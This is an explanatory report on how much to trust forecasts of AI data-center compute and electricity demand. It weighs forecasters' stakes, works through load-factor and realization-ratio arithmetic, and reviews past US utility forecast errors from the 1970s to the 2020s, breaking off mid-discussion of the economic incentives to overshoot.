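# How much to trust industry forecasts of AI compute and energy demand

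## Who forecasts AI's demand for chips and power, and what they stand to gain

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centers, buildings full of servers that draw electricity day and night. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, tracks how much they use. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their worldwide use at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than in 2024.

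A large AI data center can be ready within 12 to 24 months, while new power plants and transmission lines usually take three to seven years (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*). Electric utilities therefore have to commit to plants before they know whether the demand will come. If they forecast too high, customers can end up paying for idle equipment, and if they forecast too low, they risk blackouts, as energy consultant Stephen Bessasparis explains in his Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*.

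Most of the forecasts come from AI labs, chip makers, data center developers and utilities. Nearly all of these forecasters gain or lose depending on what others believe about the forecast. That alone does not make a number wrong, but it is a reason to check where the number came from.

### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and computations

Forecasters state AI's demand in two units that headlines often mix up. A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the total used over a period, and equals one gigawatt drawn for 1,000 hours. Grid planners worry most about peak demand, the highest power drawn at any moment in a period, because power plants and lines must be able to meet it.

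Load factor links the two units. It is average power divided by peak power. A year has 8,760 hours, so a load that peaks at 1 GW uses:

- at a 60% load factor, 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.60 = 5.3 TWh a year
- at a 96% load factor, 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.96 = 8.4 TWh a year

In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) report that the US power system's average demand is about 60% of its peak, while the growth that US utilities forecast for 2025 to 2030 implies 96% for the new load. That looks too high for data centers. Dominion, which serves the world's largest cluster of them in Virginia, reported 82% for its large data centers in 2024. Wilson and colleagues suspect that some utilities assume values near 100%, which they call unrealistic.

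Nameplate capacity is the most power that a piece of equipment or a grid connection can carry, and the power drawn is usually lower. According to the IEA, data center owners often build a larger connection than they need at first and then add servers gradually. Xie and colleagues write the load of new data centers in any hour as *K* × *s*, where *K* is the scale of what is built, in megawatts (thousandths of a gigawatt), and *s* is a number between 0 and 1 for how far the sites are switched on and in use. A forecaster can estimate *K* correctly and still be far off on *s*.

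Underneath both units lies an identity:

energy used = number of computations × energy per computation

*Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) organizes its account of computing's electricity use around these two factors, the number of computations and the energy each one uses. Energy use is by definition the product of the two, so people who disagree about it must disagree about at least one factor, and both are changing fast. The IEA estimates that the energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. If energy per computation falls by 90%, total energy use doubles if the number of computations grows twentyfold, but halves if it grows fivefold. Koomey and colleagues add that growth is limited in practice by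 how many chips factories can make.

### From a lab's plan to a national total

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a good example because much of its history is public. Xie and colleagues report that Meta, which trains its own AI models, announced the site at 2 GW in December 2024 and raised the figure to 5 GW of computing capacity in 2026.

A forecast like that begins as a company's plan for computing. The company gains if investors believe it, because it needs their money. The IEA finds that data center investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, and the pace of building now depends partly on how much investors expect AI to earn.

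The plan then leads to an order for chips. Chip makers gain when investors expect high sales. They also gain when their suppliers do, because the memory that AI chips need will probably be in short supply through at least the end of 2027. They benefit from high forecasts of computing demand but low estimates of the electricity it will use, because alarm about power can delay their customers' projects. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, paid for the report by Koomey and colleagues, which found no sign of explosive growth in national electricity demand in the years up to 2023. NVIDIA's stake in that finding is relevant, but it doesn't refute the finding, because the report used public data that anyone can check.

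Next, either the technology company or a developer who builds first and leases later has to find land and power. Tenants and lenders want sites with plenty of power, so developers have good reason to advertise large projects. According to figures that Wilson and colleagues collected, the average proposed US data center doubled from 150 to 300 megawatts between 2023 and 2024, while the average operating one draws roughly 30 to 60.

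The developer then files a large-load request, an application to a utility for power. Filing gives the developer a place in line and room to expand. Developers often file with several utilities for a single project.

Bessasparis explains that an application to connect 100 megawatts in 2030 may become a data point in the utility's load forecast, which is its estimate of future electricity use or peak demand. Some utilities reduce the requested amounts first. Georgia Power's model, for example, allows for the chance that a customer will choose another utility, cancel, or draw less power than it asked for.

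Utilities benefit from high demand forecasts. Regulators let them earn a return on the capital they invest, so a forecast that justifies a new plant also raises earnings. Utilities also take the blame for blackouts, which gives them another reason to forecast high demand. For Meta's Hyperion data center, Louisiana's regulators approved three gas-fired units totaling about 2.26 GW and up to 1.5 GW of solar power for the local utility, Entergy Louisiana. Its parent company, Entergy, now plans $35.2 billion of capital spending on its utilities for 2026 to 2028, up from $30.7 billion in its December 2025 plan, with just under half going to new generation, according to S&P Global (2026). Meta has agreed by contract to cover the costs of the new plants, which makes its request for power more credible than one without a financial commitment.

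Regional grid operators also forecast demand. PJM, which runs the grid and the power market for more than 67 million people in the eastern United States, has its staff prepare a forecast that its *Load Forecast Report* (2026) calls independent. PJM owns no power plants, but its forecast affects what others pay and earn. The region's capacity costs, the payments that keep enough plants available for peak demand, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion and then $16.1 billion in successive auctions. St. John, in *Data-center power forecasts climb to unreachable heights*, attributes the rise to forecasts of data center demand, but slow connection of new plants probably contributed too. Wilson and colleagues estimate that connecting plants faster could have avoided up to half of the first increase.

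Plant owners collect those payments, so high expected demand raises what their existing plants earn. But a surplus of new plants, built for customers who never arrive, would lower those earnings. Owners therefore also have a reason to support better forecasts. *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026), from their trade group, the Electric Power Supply Association, welcomed a bill on better load forecasting that the US House of Representatives passed in September 2026.

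US utilities and grid operators file their forecasts with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and Grid Strategies, a consultancy, adds them into a national total each year. The latest edition listed in its *Load Growth Forecast Reports*, by Wilson and colleagues, is from November 2025. It forecasts that summer peak demand will grow by 166 GW between 2025 and 2030, with data centers accounting for about 90 GW of the growth. The five-year growth forecast was 24 GW in the 2022 filings.

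The 166 GW is the forecast increase in peak demand, which would bring the total to 979.5 GW in 2030. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) likewise describes it as a 20% rise on the 2025 peak. St. John mistakenly writes that peak demand will climb "to 166 gigawatts", which would mean a grid about a fifth of its present size. The tally puts growth in energy use at 32% in one place and 29% in another, apparently because the lower figure leaves out a late revision for the Southwest Power Pool region.

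Grid Strategies also has a mild stake. An outside group, the Connected Grid Initiative, sponsors the tally, and Wilson and colleagues use it to argue for more transmission lines. High growth strengthens that argument, but they still conclude that the data center part of the tally is probably about 25 GW too high.

### Who gains from low numbers

Some parties prefer low forecasts. Opponents of new gas plants in Virginia and Georgia are fighting proposals based on expected data center growth, and a lower forecast would weaken the case for the plants. Factories and other large customers help pay for new plants through their electricity rates, so they also have reason to argue for lower forecasts.

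A data center company can go from overstating its power needs to understating them once it has to pay for the capacity it requests. Indiana Michigan Power, for instance, bills its largest new customers for at least 80% of the capacity they contract for, or of their previous peak, under contracts of 12 years or more. A company unsure whether it will need 1 GW then has a reason to sign for less. A developer facing public opposition also will not want to lead with its highest estimate of power use.

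Forecasts can also be low because of how utilities count demand. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western states, leaves new data centers out of its forecast because it expects them to arrange their own energy, so the federal filings omit real demand.

### Forecasts, targets and requests

Several kinds of numbers are passed along this chain as forecasts. Strictly, a forecast is what someone expects to happen. A target is what an organization intends, such as Meta's 5 GW. A request is for the option to draw a certain amount of power. A bargaining position is a number meant to influence another party, as when a developer names a large load to win a better price from a utility. Missing a target is not in itself a forecasting error, but if a utility has copied the target into its load forecast, that forecast will be wrong too.

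Scenarios, unlike forecasts, work out what would follow from stated assumptions. The IEA's annual World Energy Outlook presents several, "none of which is a forecast", according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*. News reports usually leave out that caveat.

Forecast errors can be random or biased. Suppose 100 developers each forecast 300 MW, and each misses by about 150 MW, some high and some low, independently of one another. Most of these random errors cancel, so the 30 GW total is off by only about 1.5 GW. If every developer instead forecasts 75 MW too high, the total is 7.5 GW too high, and adding more developers does not help. Forecasters with a stake in the outcome can introduce this bias through sincere hope or deliberate inflation. A mistaken assumption that all the forecasters share, such as how quickly businesses will adopt AI, has the same effect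 even when everyone acts in good faith.

The realization ratio is the actual value divided by the forecast value, and one minus that ratio is the discount that would have corrected the forecast. The result depends heavily on whether the ratio is calculated for a total or for growth. In 2022, US utilities expected peak demand to rise from 804 GW to 822 GW by 2025. Wilson and colleagues put the 2025 figure at 829 GW. The utilities were nearly right about the total, with a ratio of 1.01, but their forecast fell well short on growth, with a ratio of 25 divided by 18, or about 1.4.

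If data centers add 65 GW by 2030 instead of the forecast 90 GW and all other growth matches the forecast, the ratio of actual to forecast will be 0.97 for total peak demand, 0.85 for all growth and 0.72 for data center growth. Wilson and colleagues call this an overstatement of about 40%, because they divide the 25 GW shortfall by 65 GW. Correcting the published forecast takes a discount of 28%, which is 25 GW divided by 90 GW.

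### The current headline numbers

The IEA projects that the world's data centers will use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly twice what they used in 2025. In November 2026 it again warned that their energy use could double by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

Other forecasters start from different evidence. The research firm BloombergNEF based its US forecast on chips (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). Bank of America's analysts compared data center demand with the capacity that utilities plan to add (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities help fund, counted sites in each state that were operating, under construction or announced (*Powering Intelligence 2026*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) published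 a projection for ERCOT, the grid that covers most of Texas. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a government statistics agency, forecasts only a year or so ahead and covers all electricity use (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*).

| Source | Date | Quantity | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 2026 | World data centers: about 950 TWh in 2030, from 485 TWh in 2025 | Intergovernmental; sells no power or chips |
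| Wilson and colleagues | Nov 2025 | US peak demand: 166 GW of growth, 2025 to 2030 | Utilities supply the numbers; the tally's authors favor more transmission |
| EPRI | 2026 | Data centers: 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, from 4% to 5% | Utilities help fund it |
| BloombergNEF, reported by Walton | July 2026 | US data centers: about 118 GW by 2030, 207 GW by 2033 | Sells research to investors and industry |
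| Bank of America, reported by Wilden | July 2026 | US data center demand outpaces planned utility additions by over 100 GW through 2030 | Finances energy and technology companies |
| S&P Global | July 2026 | ERCOT data centers: 2.2 GW in 2025, possibly 8 GW by 2030 | Sells data and research |
| EIA, reported by Walton | Sept 2026 | All US electricity use: up 2% in 2026 and again in 2027 | Government agency; sells no power |

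BloombergNEF's and the IEA's figures are hard to reconcile. At Dominion's 82% load factor, BloombergNEF's 118 GW would use about 850 TWh a year in the United States, leaving only about 100 TWh of the IEA's 950 for the rest of the world. Either one of the two figures is far off, or BloombergNEF's includes a lot of capacity that will run far below full power.

The forecasts have also changed at different rates. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, published in 2025, gave a base case of 945 TWh for 2030, and the agency's figure has barely changed since. EPRI's latest range is 60% above its previous one, and the utilities' five-year growth forecast is almost seven times what it was in 2022. The utilities' forecast has risen most, and they are also the ones that earn a return on building to meet it. But they forecast too little growth for 2022 to 2025, which leaves open how much a reader should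 lower such numbers.

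## Past electricity forecasts compared with actual demand

US utilities have published long-range forecasts for decades. They greatly overestimated demand growth after 1973 and again in the mid-2000s, and underestimated it after 1983 and in the early 2020s.

### The NERC fan

Each year the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, added up the country's utility forecasts and published a ten-year projection. Plotted together, the projections from 1974 onward look like a fan because each rises less steeply than the one before. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) reports that the projections proved too high despite these yearly reductions.

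Electricity use grew 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), a chapter of a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In the early 1970s, most utilities forecast demand by extending a trend line, ignoring economic growth and how customers respond to price. After falling for 20 years, the price of electricity rose about 4% a year faster than inflation between 1970 and 1982.

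By then the utilities had started building for the growth they expected. They canceled more than 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, after spending almost $10 billion (in 1982 dollars) at the 26 costliest sites. Despite the cancellations, US generating capacity grew by almost half from 1973 to 1982. The reserve margin, the percentage by which capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from 21% to a high of about 37%.

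Nelson and colleagues compared NERC's projections with forecasts from simple models built on well-established techniques, to test whether a forecaster with nothing to gain would have done better. An earlier report for EPRI, *NERC summary load forecasts*, examined the projections of 1974 to 1983 and attributed their errors to an unexpected economic slowdown and to utilities' misjudgment of prices. Utilities either expected the price increases to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would cut back.

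Some arithmetic with the growth rates above shows how easily an honest forecaster could have gone wrong. Suppose someone in 1973 had extended the old trend to 1982:

- forecast: 1.071^9 = 1.85, or 85% growth
- actual: 1.026^9 = 1.26, or 26% growth

Actual demand was 68% of the forecast, and actual growth was about 30% of forecast growth. Forecasters could miss by that much without any motive to exaggerate.

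Updating a forecast every year doesn't necessarily stop it from being too high. Suppose the forecaster predicts the average growth rate of the previous ten years, and actual growth drops overnight from 7.1% to 2.6%. Each slow year then replaces a fast one in the average and lowers the forecast by 0.45 percentage points. The forecast is still 4.9% after five years and 3.1% after nine. Like the NERC fan, it falls every year but remains too high. The utilities' own forecast of annual growth for 1983 to 1992 was 2.9%.

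That doesn't excuse the utilities. A forecaster who uses all the available information should revise up about as often as down, so nine downward revisions in a row would have a probability of 1 in 512. Someone who noticed the pattern in 1979 could have cut the forecast further. But slow learning and a wish to build would both produce this pattern, so we can't tell from the fan of forecasts alone which one caused it.

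### Forecasts for the year 2000

Forecasters outside the utilities made similar errors. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed forecasts of total US energy use in 2000, which includes gasoline and heating fuel as well as electricity. Actual use was about 103 exajoules (one exajoule is about 278 TWh). Almost every forecast from the 1970s was higher, and the last official one before the 1973 oil embargo was 201 exajoules.

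A case from 1979 suggests that energy prices only partly explain the forecasting errors, although many forecasters at the time blamed prices. The energy economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to those of 2000 and still forecast 168 exajoules, over 60% too much. Models like theirs give the right answer only if the user enters prices several times higher than the real ones. These models lacked a way to represent technology becoming more efficient over time.

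Craig and colleagues cite an analysis of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982 that found econometric models, which estimate demand from variables such as price and income, did no better than simpler forecasts based on trend lines and judgment.

The most accurate forecast of total US energy use in 2000 came from an advocate, Amory Lovins, who wanted to show that the country could run on much less energy and switch to renewables. His scenario was almost exactly right about the total, but it had energy use falling by then, while actual use rose 1.7% a year in the 1990s. It also included no nuclear power. Dozens of forecasts covered a wide range and actual use turned out to be low, so one of the lowest forecasts was likely to be close. His success is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of advocates in general.

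The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that then promoted nuclear power, had the opposite interest. Craig and colleagues say it designed a 1962 forecast to sell reactors by arguing that electricity demand would keep growing. The Commission extended the historical growth rate to 2000 and added optimistic estimates of reactor costs. Utilities subsidized early reactor orders because of this optimism.

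The forecast would have looked sensible for a decade, because demand kept growing at about 7% a year until 1972. The Commission had used the same method as forecasters who had no stake in selling reactors. A forecaster with a stake in the result can choose a respectable method because it gives a convenient answer, and a reader who checks only the method will find nothing wrong.

The Commission was less accurate in forecasting nuclear capacity. In 1972 it expected the country to have 825 to 1,500 GW of reactors by 2000. The country had 99 GW in 1994, less than an eighth of the low estimate.

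### Five reactors in Washington State

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, set out to build five reactors in the 1970s and finished one, according to a history of the project by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a planning body that Congress created in 1980.

The demand forecast behind the reactors was partly circular. Many small utilities had no forecasters, so the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams, prepared forecasts for them. The utilities sent these to a regional committee, which added them up and reported the total to Bonneville. Bonneville then cited that total when it warned the same utilities of shortages.

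GAO's *Bonneville Power Administration And Rural Electrification Administration Actions And Activities Affecting Utility* (1982), an audit for Congress, reports that the utilities Bonneville helped with forecasting accounted for about 20% of the region's projected demand in 1974. Federal agencies and factories that bought directly from Bonneville made up another 20%, and private and large public utilities forecast the remaining 60% on their own. GAO found no indication that Bonneville had independently evaluated the methods behind the total, possibly because the projected growth of 6% to 7% a year matched forecasts for the rest of the country.

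In June 1976 Bonneville formally notified its customers that it would not be able to meet future growth in their demand. The next month, 88 public utilities signed contracts that obliged them to pay for the fourth and fifth reactors even if the plants never ran. Several of them told GAO that the notice strongly influenced their decision.

Seattle refused after its own study, commissioned when an environmental group sued, predicted that conservation and higher prices would hold down demand. The regional committee had assumed that customers would not use less electricity as prices rose. Seattle's study shows that the information available in 1976 was enough for a better forecast. In the 1970s, California's energy commission also predicted slower growth, partly because nearly every home in the hot Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning.

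The Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee lowered its forecasts, but its *West Group Forecast* (1977) still projected too much growth, at 4.5% a year in energy use and 4.6% in peak demand. According to the Council, the committee's forecasts of the 1970s were too high by as much as 600 to 1,600 megawatts a year, the output of about half to one and a half reactors.

The forecasts also reached investors. Financial History (2022) reports that the documents offering the project's bonds consistently overstated the region's demand for power.

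The Supply System's cost estimate for all five reactors rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. To cover its share, Bonneville raised its rates four times between 1979 and 1983, to more than six times their earlier level. Electricity use in the region was falling by 1981.

The Supply System canceled the fourth and fifth reactors in January 1982. In 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the legal authority to sign the contracts, and the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. With interest, repayment would have cost about $7.2 billion, according to the court's opinion (Brachtenbach, in *Chemical Bank*). Bondholders eventually got back about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. Bonneville is still paying for two other unfinished reactors. It paid $87 million in 2020 and will owe money on the project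 until 2044.

The demand forecast was only one cause of this. Construction problems, record interest rates and the court ruling also caused much of it. But the forecast and the cost overruns were connected. Utilities built expensive plants because they expected demand to grow, the plants pushed up prices, and higher prices gave customers a reason to use less electricity.

### Twelve western utilities after 2003

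The most detailed comparison is *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research center. It compares the long-term plans that 12 western utilities made between 2003 and 2007 with actual demand through 2014. These utilities accounted for about a third of electricity sales in the western grid region. The sample leaves out California's three large private utilities, which plan under different rules.

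Carvallo and colleagues measured the error in total energy use by subtracting actual use from the forecast in each year, adding up the differences, and dividing by all the energy used over the period. They measured the error in growth by comparing the average annual growth rates of forecast and actual demand. Before making either calculation, they subtracted expected savings from efficiency programs from the forecasts, because actual demand already reflects those savings.

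| Utility | Error in total energy | Energy growth, forecast | Energy growth, actual | Peak growth, forecast | Peak growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric | 19% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Avista | 17% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Nevada Power | 13% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.4% | −0.1% |
| Sierra Pacific | 12% | 1.4% | −0.9% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Idaho Power | 10% | 1.4% | −0.1% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
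| Public Service Company of New Mexico | 7% | 2.2% | −1.4% | 1.9% | −0.8% |
| Public Service Company of Colorado | 6% | 1.8% | −0.4% | 2.1% | −0.5% |
| Los Angeles Department of Water and Power | 6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| PacifiCorp | 6% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Seattle City Light | 5% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Puget Sound Energy | 1% | 1.7% | −0.2% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| NorthWestern Energy | −2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | none given | 4.1% |

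Only NorthWestern and possibly PacifiCorp underestimated energy growth. A separate table in the study, which starts in 2006, lists PacifiCorp's forecast growth as 1.1% a year and its actual growth as 1.5%.

On average, the 12 utilities forecast that energy demand would grow 1.6% a year, but actual growth was roughly zero. Their combined forecasts for total energy were 7.5% too high, a realization ratio of 0.93. Their forecasts of peak demand, which matters more for deciding how many plants to build, were more accurate. The 11 utilities that forecast peak demand expected it to grow 1.6% a year on average, and it grew 0.8%.

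Puget Sound Energy was almost exactly right about the total and completely wrong about growth. From 2006 to 2014 it forecast only 1% more energy than its customers used. But it expected use to grow 1.7% a year, and use fell 0.2% a year. If both series start at 100, then after eight years:

- forecast: 100 × 1.017^8 = 114.4, an increase of 14.4
- actual: 100 × 0.998^8 = 98.4, a decrease of 1.6

Puget's energy use fell 1.6%, while its forecast showed growth of 14.4%. The realization ratio for growth is therefore −0.11, and correcting the forecast would have taken a discount of 111%. The forecast total was still nearly right because the forecast was too low in the early years and too high in the later ones. A forecast that started about 6% below actual use and ended about 9% above it would produce both the nearly correct total and the error in growth. A utility with enough plants in 2006 would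 have needed no new ones to supply Puget's 2014 energy use, but the forecast pointed to a substantial increase.

The 2008 recession explains much of the overestimate. *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2018), a later article on the same utilities, names overestimated economic growth as a key reason. Nobody could fairly expect a planner in 2005 to predict the recession's timing and depth.

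It is harder to excuse the forecasts that came afterward. Avista, which serves eastern Washington and northern Idaho, forecast growth to 2014 four times:

- from 2006: 2.35% a year, against an actual −0.07%
- from 2007: 2.60%, against −0.38%
- from 2009: 1.78%, against −0.41%
- from 2011: 1.62%, against −1.11%

Avista expected the recession to end by 2011 in both its 2009 and 2011 plans. Ten of the 12 utilities made a forecast starting in 2010 or later, and all ten forecasts were too high. All of these comparisons end in 2014, which was warmer than average, and some cover only two years, so weather may have exaggerated the errors, though it is unlikely to have caused all ten.

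The utilities were also too confident. Nine of them published a low case for energy growth alongside the main forecast, and actual growth was below the low case for seven. Craig and colleagues found the same overconfidence in energy forecasts from the 1950s to the 1970s.

Utilities that sold more of their power to industry tended to have larger errors. Carvallo and colleagues suggest a reason unrelated to utility profits: industrial customers often tell a utility when they plan to move in or expand, but rarely when they plan to close or shrink. A utility that relies on these reports will therefore count most of the gains and few of the losses. Data center developers also announce their plans early, so the same problem could affect today's forecasts.

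### When utilities forecast too low

NERC's forecasts went from too high to too low in the 1980s. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (2004) compared NERC's forecasts of growth in US summer peak demand since 1983 with actual growth. NERC had forecast too little growth in every period with actual data, and its five-year forecasts were also too low every time.

The low forecasts of the 1980s suggest that utilities don't always inflate demand so that they can build. The same industry body was still adding up utility forecasts, and regulators still let utilities earn a return on new plants, but building had become less attractive. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* notes that by 1981 the average utility's stock sold for 70% of book value (the company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts). Issuing new shares at that price to pay for a plant would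 have reduced the value of existing shares. Low forecasts may therefore have suited utilities in the 1980s, as high forecasts had earlier.

Slow adjustment could also explain the reversal, because a forecaster who relies on the last ten years will predict too much demand after growth slows and too little after it picks up.

There is less evidence from forecasts made before 1973. In 1963 Resources for the Future, a research institute, forecast total US energy use and underestimated growth over the rest of the decade. The oil shocks then slowed growth enough to make its forecast for 1980 about right. Its forecast for 2000 was 141 exajoules, far above the actual 103, so its accuracy in 1980 was a poor guide to its later accuracy.

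Some western utilities also underestimated growth in peak demand after 2003. Los Angeles expected peak demand to grow 0.3% a year, but it grew 1.8%. Sierra Pacific expected 1.7% and got 3.4%. Both overestimated growth in total energy use over the same years. Peak demand can rise while total use stagnates if customers concentrate more of their use in the hottest hours, and several utilities reported falling load factors (the ratio of average to peak demand). Applying the same discount to these utilities' energy and peak forecasts would have made the peak forecasts less accurate.

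The latest underestimate was in the 2022 filings, made just before utilities began including the AI boom in their plans. Peak demand grew 7 GW more by 2025 than those filings forecast. The gap is less than 1% of US peak demand, and a hot summer could explain much of it. Carvallo and colleagues point out that weather affects comparisons over short periods more than those over long ones.

Utilities have since raised their forecasts steeply, but demand has not yet risen to match. Their 2025 forecasts imply that electricity use will grow 5.2% to 5.7% a year until 2030. If use grows only 2% a year in 2026 and 2027, as the EIA expects, it would have to grow 7.4% to 8.3% a year from 2028 to 2030 to meet the utilities' forecasts.

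The United States last sustained growth near that rate between 1960 and 1972. Many data centers could still open late in the decade, so a slow start doesn't prove the forecasts wrong. But the utilities' newer forecasts aren't necessarily conservative just because their 2022 forecasts were too low.

### How many independent cases the record contains

Eleven of 12 western utilities overestimated energy growth. If their errors were independent, this would be strong evidence of bias, because forecasts equally likely to be too high or too low would produce 11 or more overestimates only about 1 time in 315.

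However, the utilities weren't independent cases, because the same recession hit all of them and most came to buy their economic forecasts from the same firm, IHS Global Insight. One planner told Carvallo and colleagues that an outside firm's forecasts had consistently overstated the local recovery. The planner added that using an outside forecast protected the utility from criticism, because regulators' staff often trusted outside forecasts more than the utility's own.

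A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of *n* forecasts have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as informative as this many independent forecasts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, 12 utilities provide as much evidence as 12 / 6.5, or fewer than two, independent cases. The true correlation is unknown, but a deep recession could easily make it that high. Adding more utilities barely helps, because even an unlimited number with that correlation would provide only as much evidence as two independent cases.

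The same caution applies to other surveys from those years. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Customers Pay When Big Utilities Make Big Errors In Electricity Forecasts* (2019) covers seven of the ten largest US utilities and found forecasts 17% too high on average over three years. It also cites a Rocky Mountain Institute survey in which utilities overestimated peak demand by an average of 12% over ten years. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance campaigns against monopoly utilities and suggests that profit encourages the errors. The report's oldest forecasts date from 2006 to 2008, so they ran into the same recession as the Berkeley sample. They add to the evidence about that recession's effect but are little help in judging utilities' forecasts from other periods.

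The record contains about four episodes of forecast error, counting episodes rather than individual utilities. Forecasts were too high after 1973, too low after 1983, too high after the mid-2000s and too low after 2022. Because the errors are evenly split, they give no reason to think that utilities generally overestimate demand, but they do suggest that forecasters are slow to notice when growth changes. Better evidence of this slowness comes from utilities that kept making the same mistake after the shock was over, as Avista did in 2011 and the industry did through the 1970s.

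Some planners may also set their forecasts high deliberately. *Electricity Demand Growth and Forecasting in a Time of Change*, a 2024 presentation to state energy officials by Fox-Penner, Tsuchida and colleagues, describes the traditional practice as weighing the chance and cost of forecasting too high or too low. If a blackout costs more than an idle plant, a utility may sensibly prepare for more demand than it expects. Comparing that higher number with actual demand will then make the utility look biased, because the number was not simply its best estimate of demand.

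Fox-Penner and colleagues argue that forecasting too low has worse consequences than it used to because new plants and power lines take so long to connect. They also point out that when supply can't keep up, a short-term demand forecast is in effect a forecast of supply. Demand that can't be connected won't appear in the actual figures, even if the customers exist. Two groups that favor cleaner grids and clean energy purchases supported their work.

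High forecasts matter most if they lead utilities to build too much. In the Berkeley study, the 12 utilities bought close to the amount of new capacity they had originally planned, even after demand fell short. Between 2007 and 2014 they added over 8 GW of capacity available at peak, while their combined peak demand grew by less than 1 GW. Retirements of old plants explain only about a third of the excess.

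Rules requiring more renewable power may explain some of the rest, and utilities may have wanted spare capacity in case demand recovered quickly. Carvallo and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasts may matter less for purchases than people generally believe. Many of the utilities had modeled a low-demand future and found that they should buy less or buy later, but few had written down what they would do if it happened. A utility therefore needs a plan for delaying or canceling purchases when demand falls short, even if its regulator has lowered the forecast.

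## Why an interested forecaster would overshoot: the economic theory

We can infer little about motive from the utilities' past errors. Economic theory can help predict when a forecaster's stake in the outcome should push a forecast up, and by how much. Five mechanisms apply to forecasts of AI's power demand, and some of them work even if everyone publishes numbers they believe.

### Earning a return on what gets built

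Regulators let a utility earn a percentage return on its rate base, the money it has invested in plants and lines and not yet recovered from customers. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, analyzed a monopoly under this kind of limit and applied the model to telephone and telegraph companies. They found that such a firm uses more capital than it would if it produced at the lowest cost, because a larger rate base raises the profit it may keep.

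The incentive depends on the gap between the return a utility is allowed to earn and what it pays for capital. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion plant, may earn 10% on it, and pays its investors 8%. Shareholders gain $20 million in the first year. The annual gain shrinks as customers pay off the plant in equal installments over 30 years, and all the gains together are worth about $156 million on the day the plant opens.

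Now suppose the demand never comes. Regulators can refuse to let the utility charge customers for a plant if they judge the decision to build imprudent. If the utility then loses the full $1 billion, and the chance of this is *p*, building the useless plant still pays as long as:

(1 − *p*) × $156 million > *p* × $1,000 million

That is true for any *p* below 13.5%. If demand has a 50% chance of arriving, the utility can accept a 27% chance of refusal when it doesn't arrive.

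If the permitted return only matches the cost of capital, shareholders gain nothing from a bigger rate base, and if it is lower, they lose money on every new plant. Utilities may have been in that position in the 1980s, when they forecast too low.

*A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987), a Federal Reserve working paper, lists four studies from the 1970s that found that electric utilities used too much capital, but the wider evidence is mixed. The model also leaves out forecasts, which matter because a utility has to show regulators that customers will need the plant.

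London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) concludes that a utility that owns its plants has no strong incentive to be skeptical of forecast growth. The consultancy wrote it for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that benefits if regulators doubt the forecasts. The report concedes that utilities are made more cautious by prudence reviews and by delays before new investment counts toward prices.

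Customers face a risk even when the forecast is right. London Economics International estimates that a data center lasts about 15 years and a gas plant 30 to 40. A data center could open on schedule, close after 15 years, and leave other customers to pay half the cost of a 30-year plant.

### When a shortage costs more than a surplus

A planner who wants to protect customers from blackouts can calculate how far above expected demand to aim. Suppose a gigawatt of shortage costs four times as much as a gigawatt of surplus. One more gigawatt of capacity then saves 4 if demand exceeds the plan and wastes 1 if it doesn't. If *F* is the chance that demand stays below the plan, adding capacity pays until:

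4 × (1 − *F*) = 1 × *F*, so *F* = 0.8

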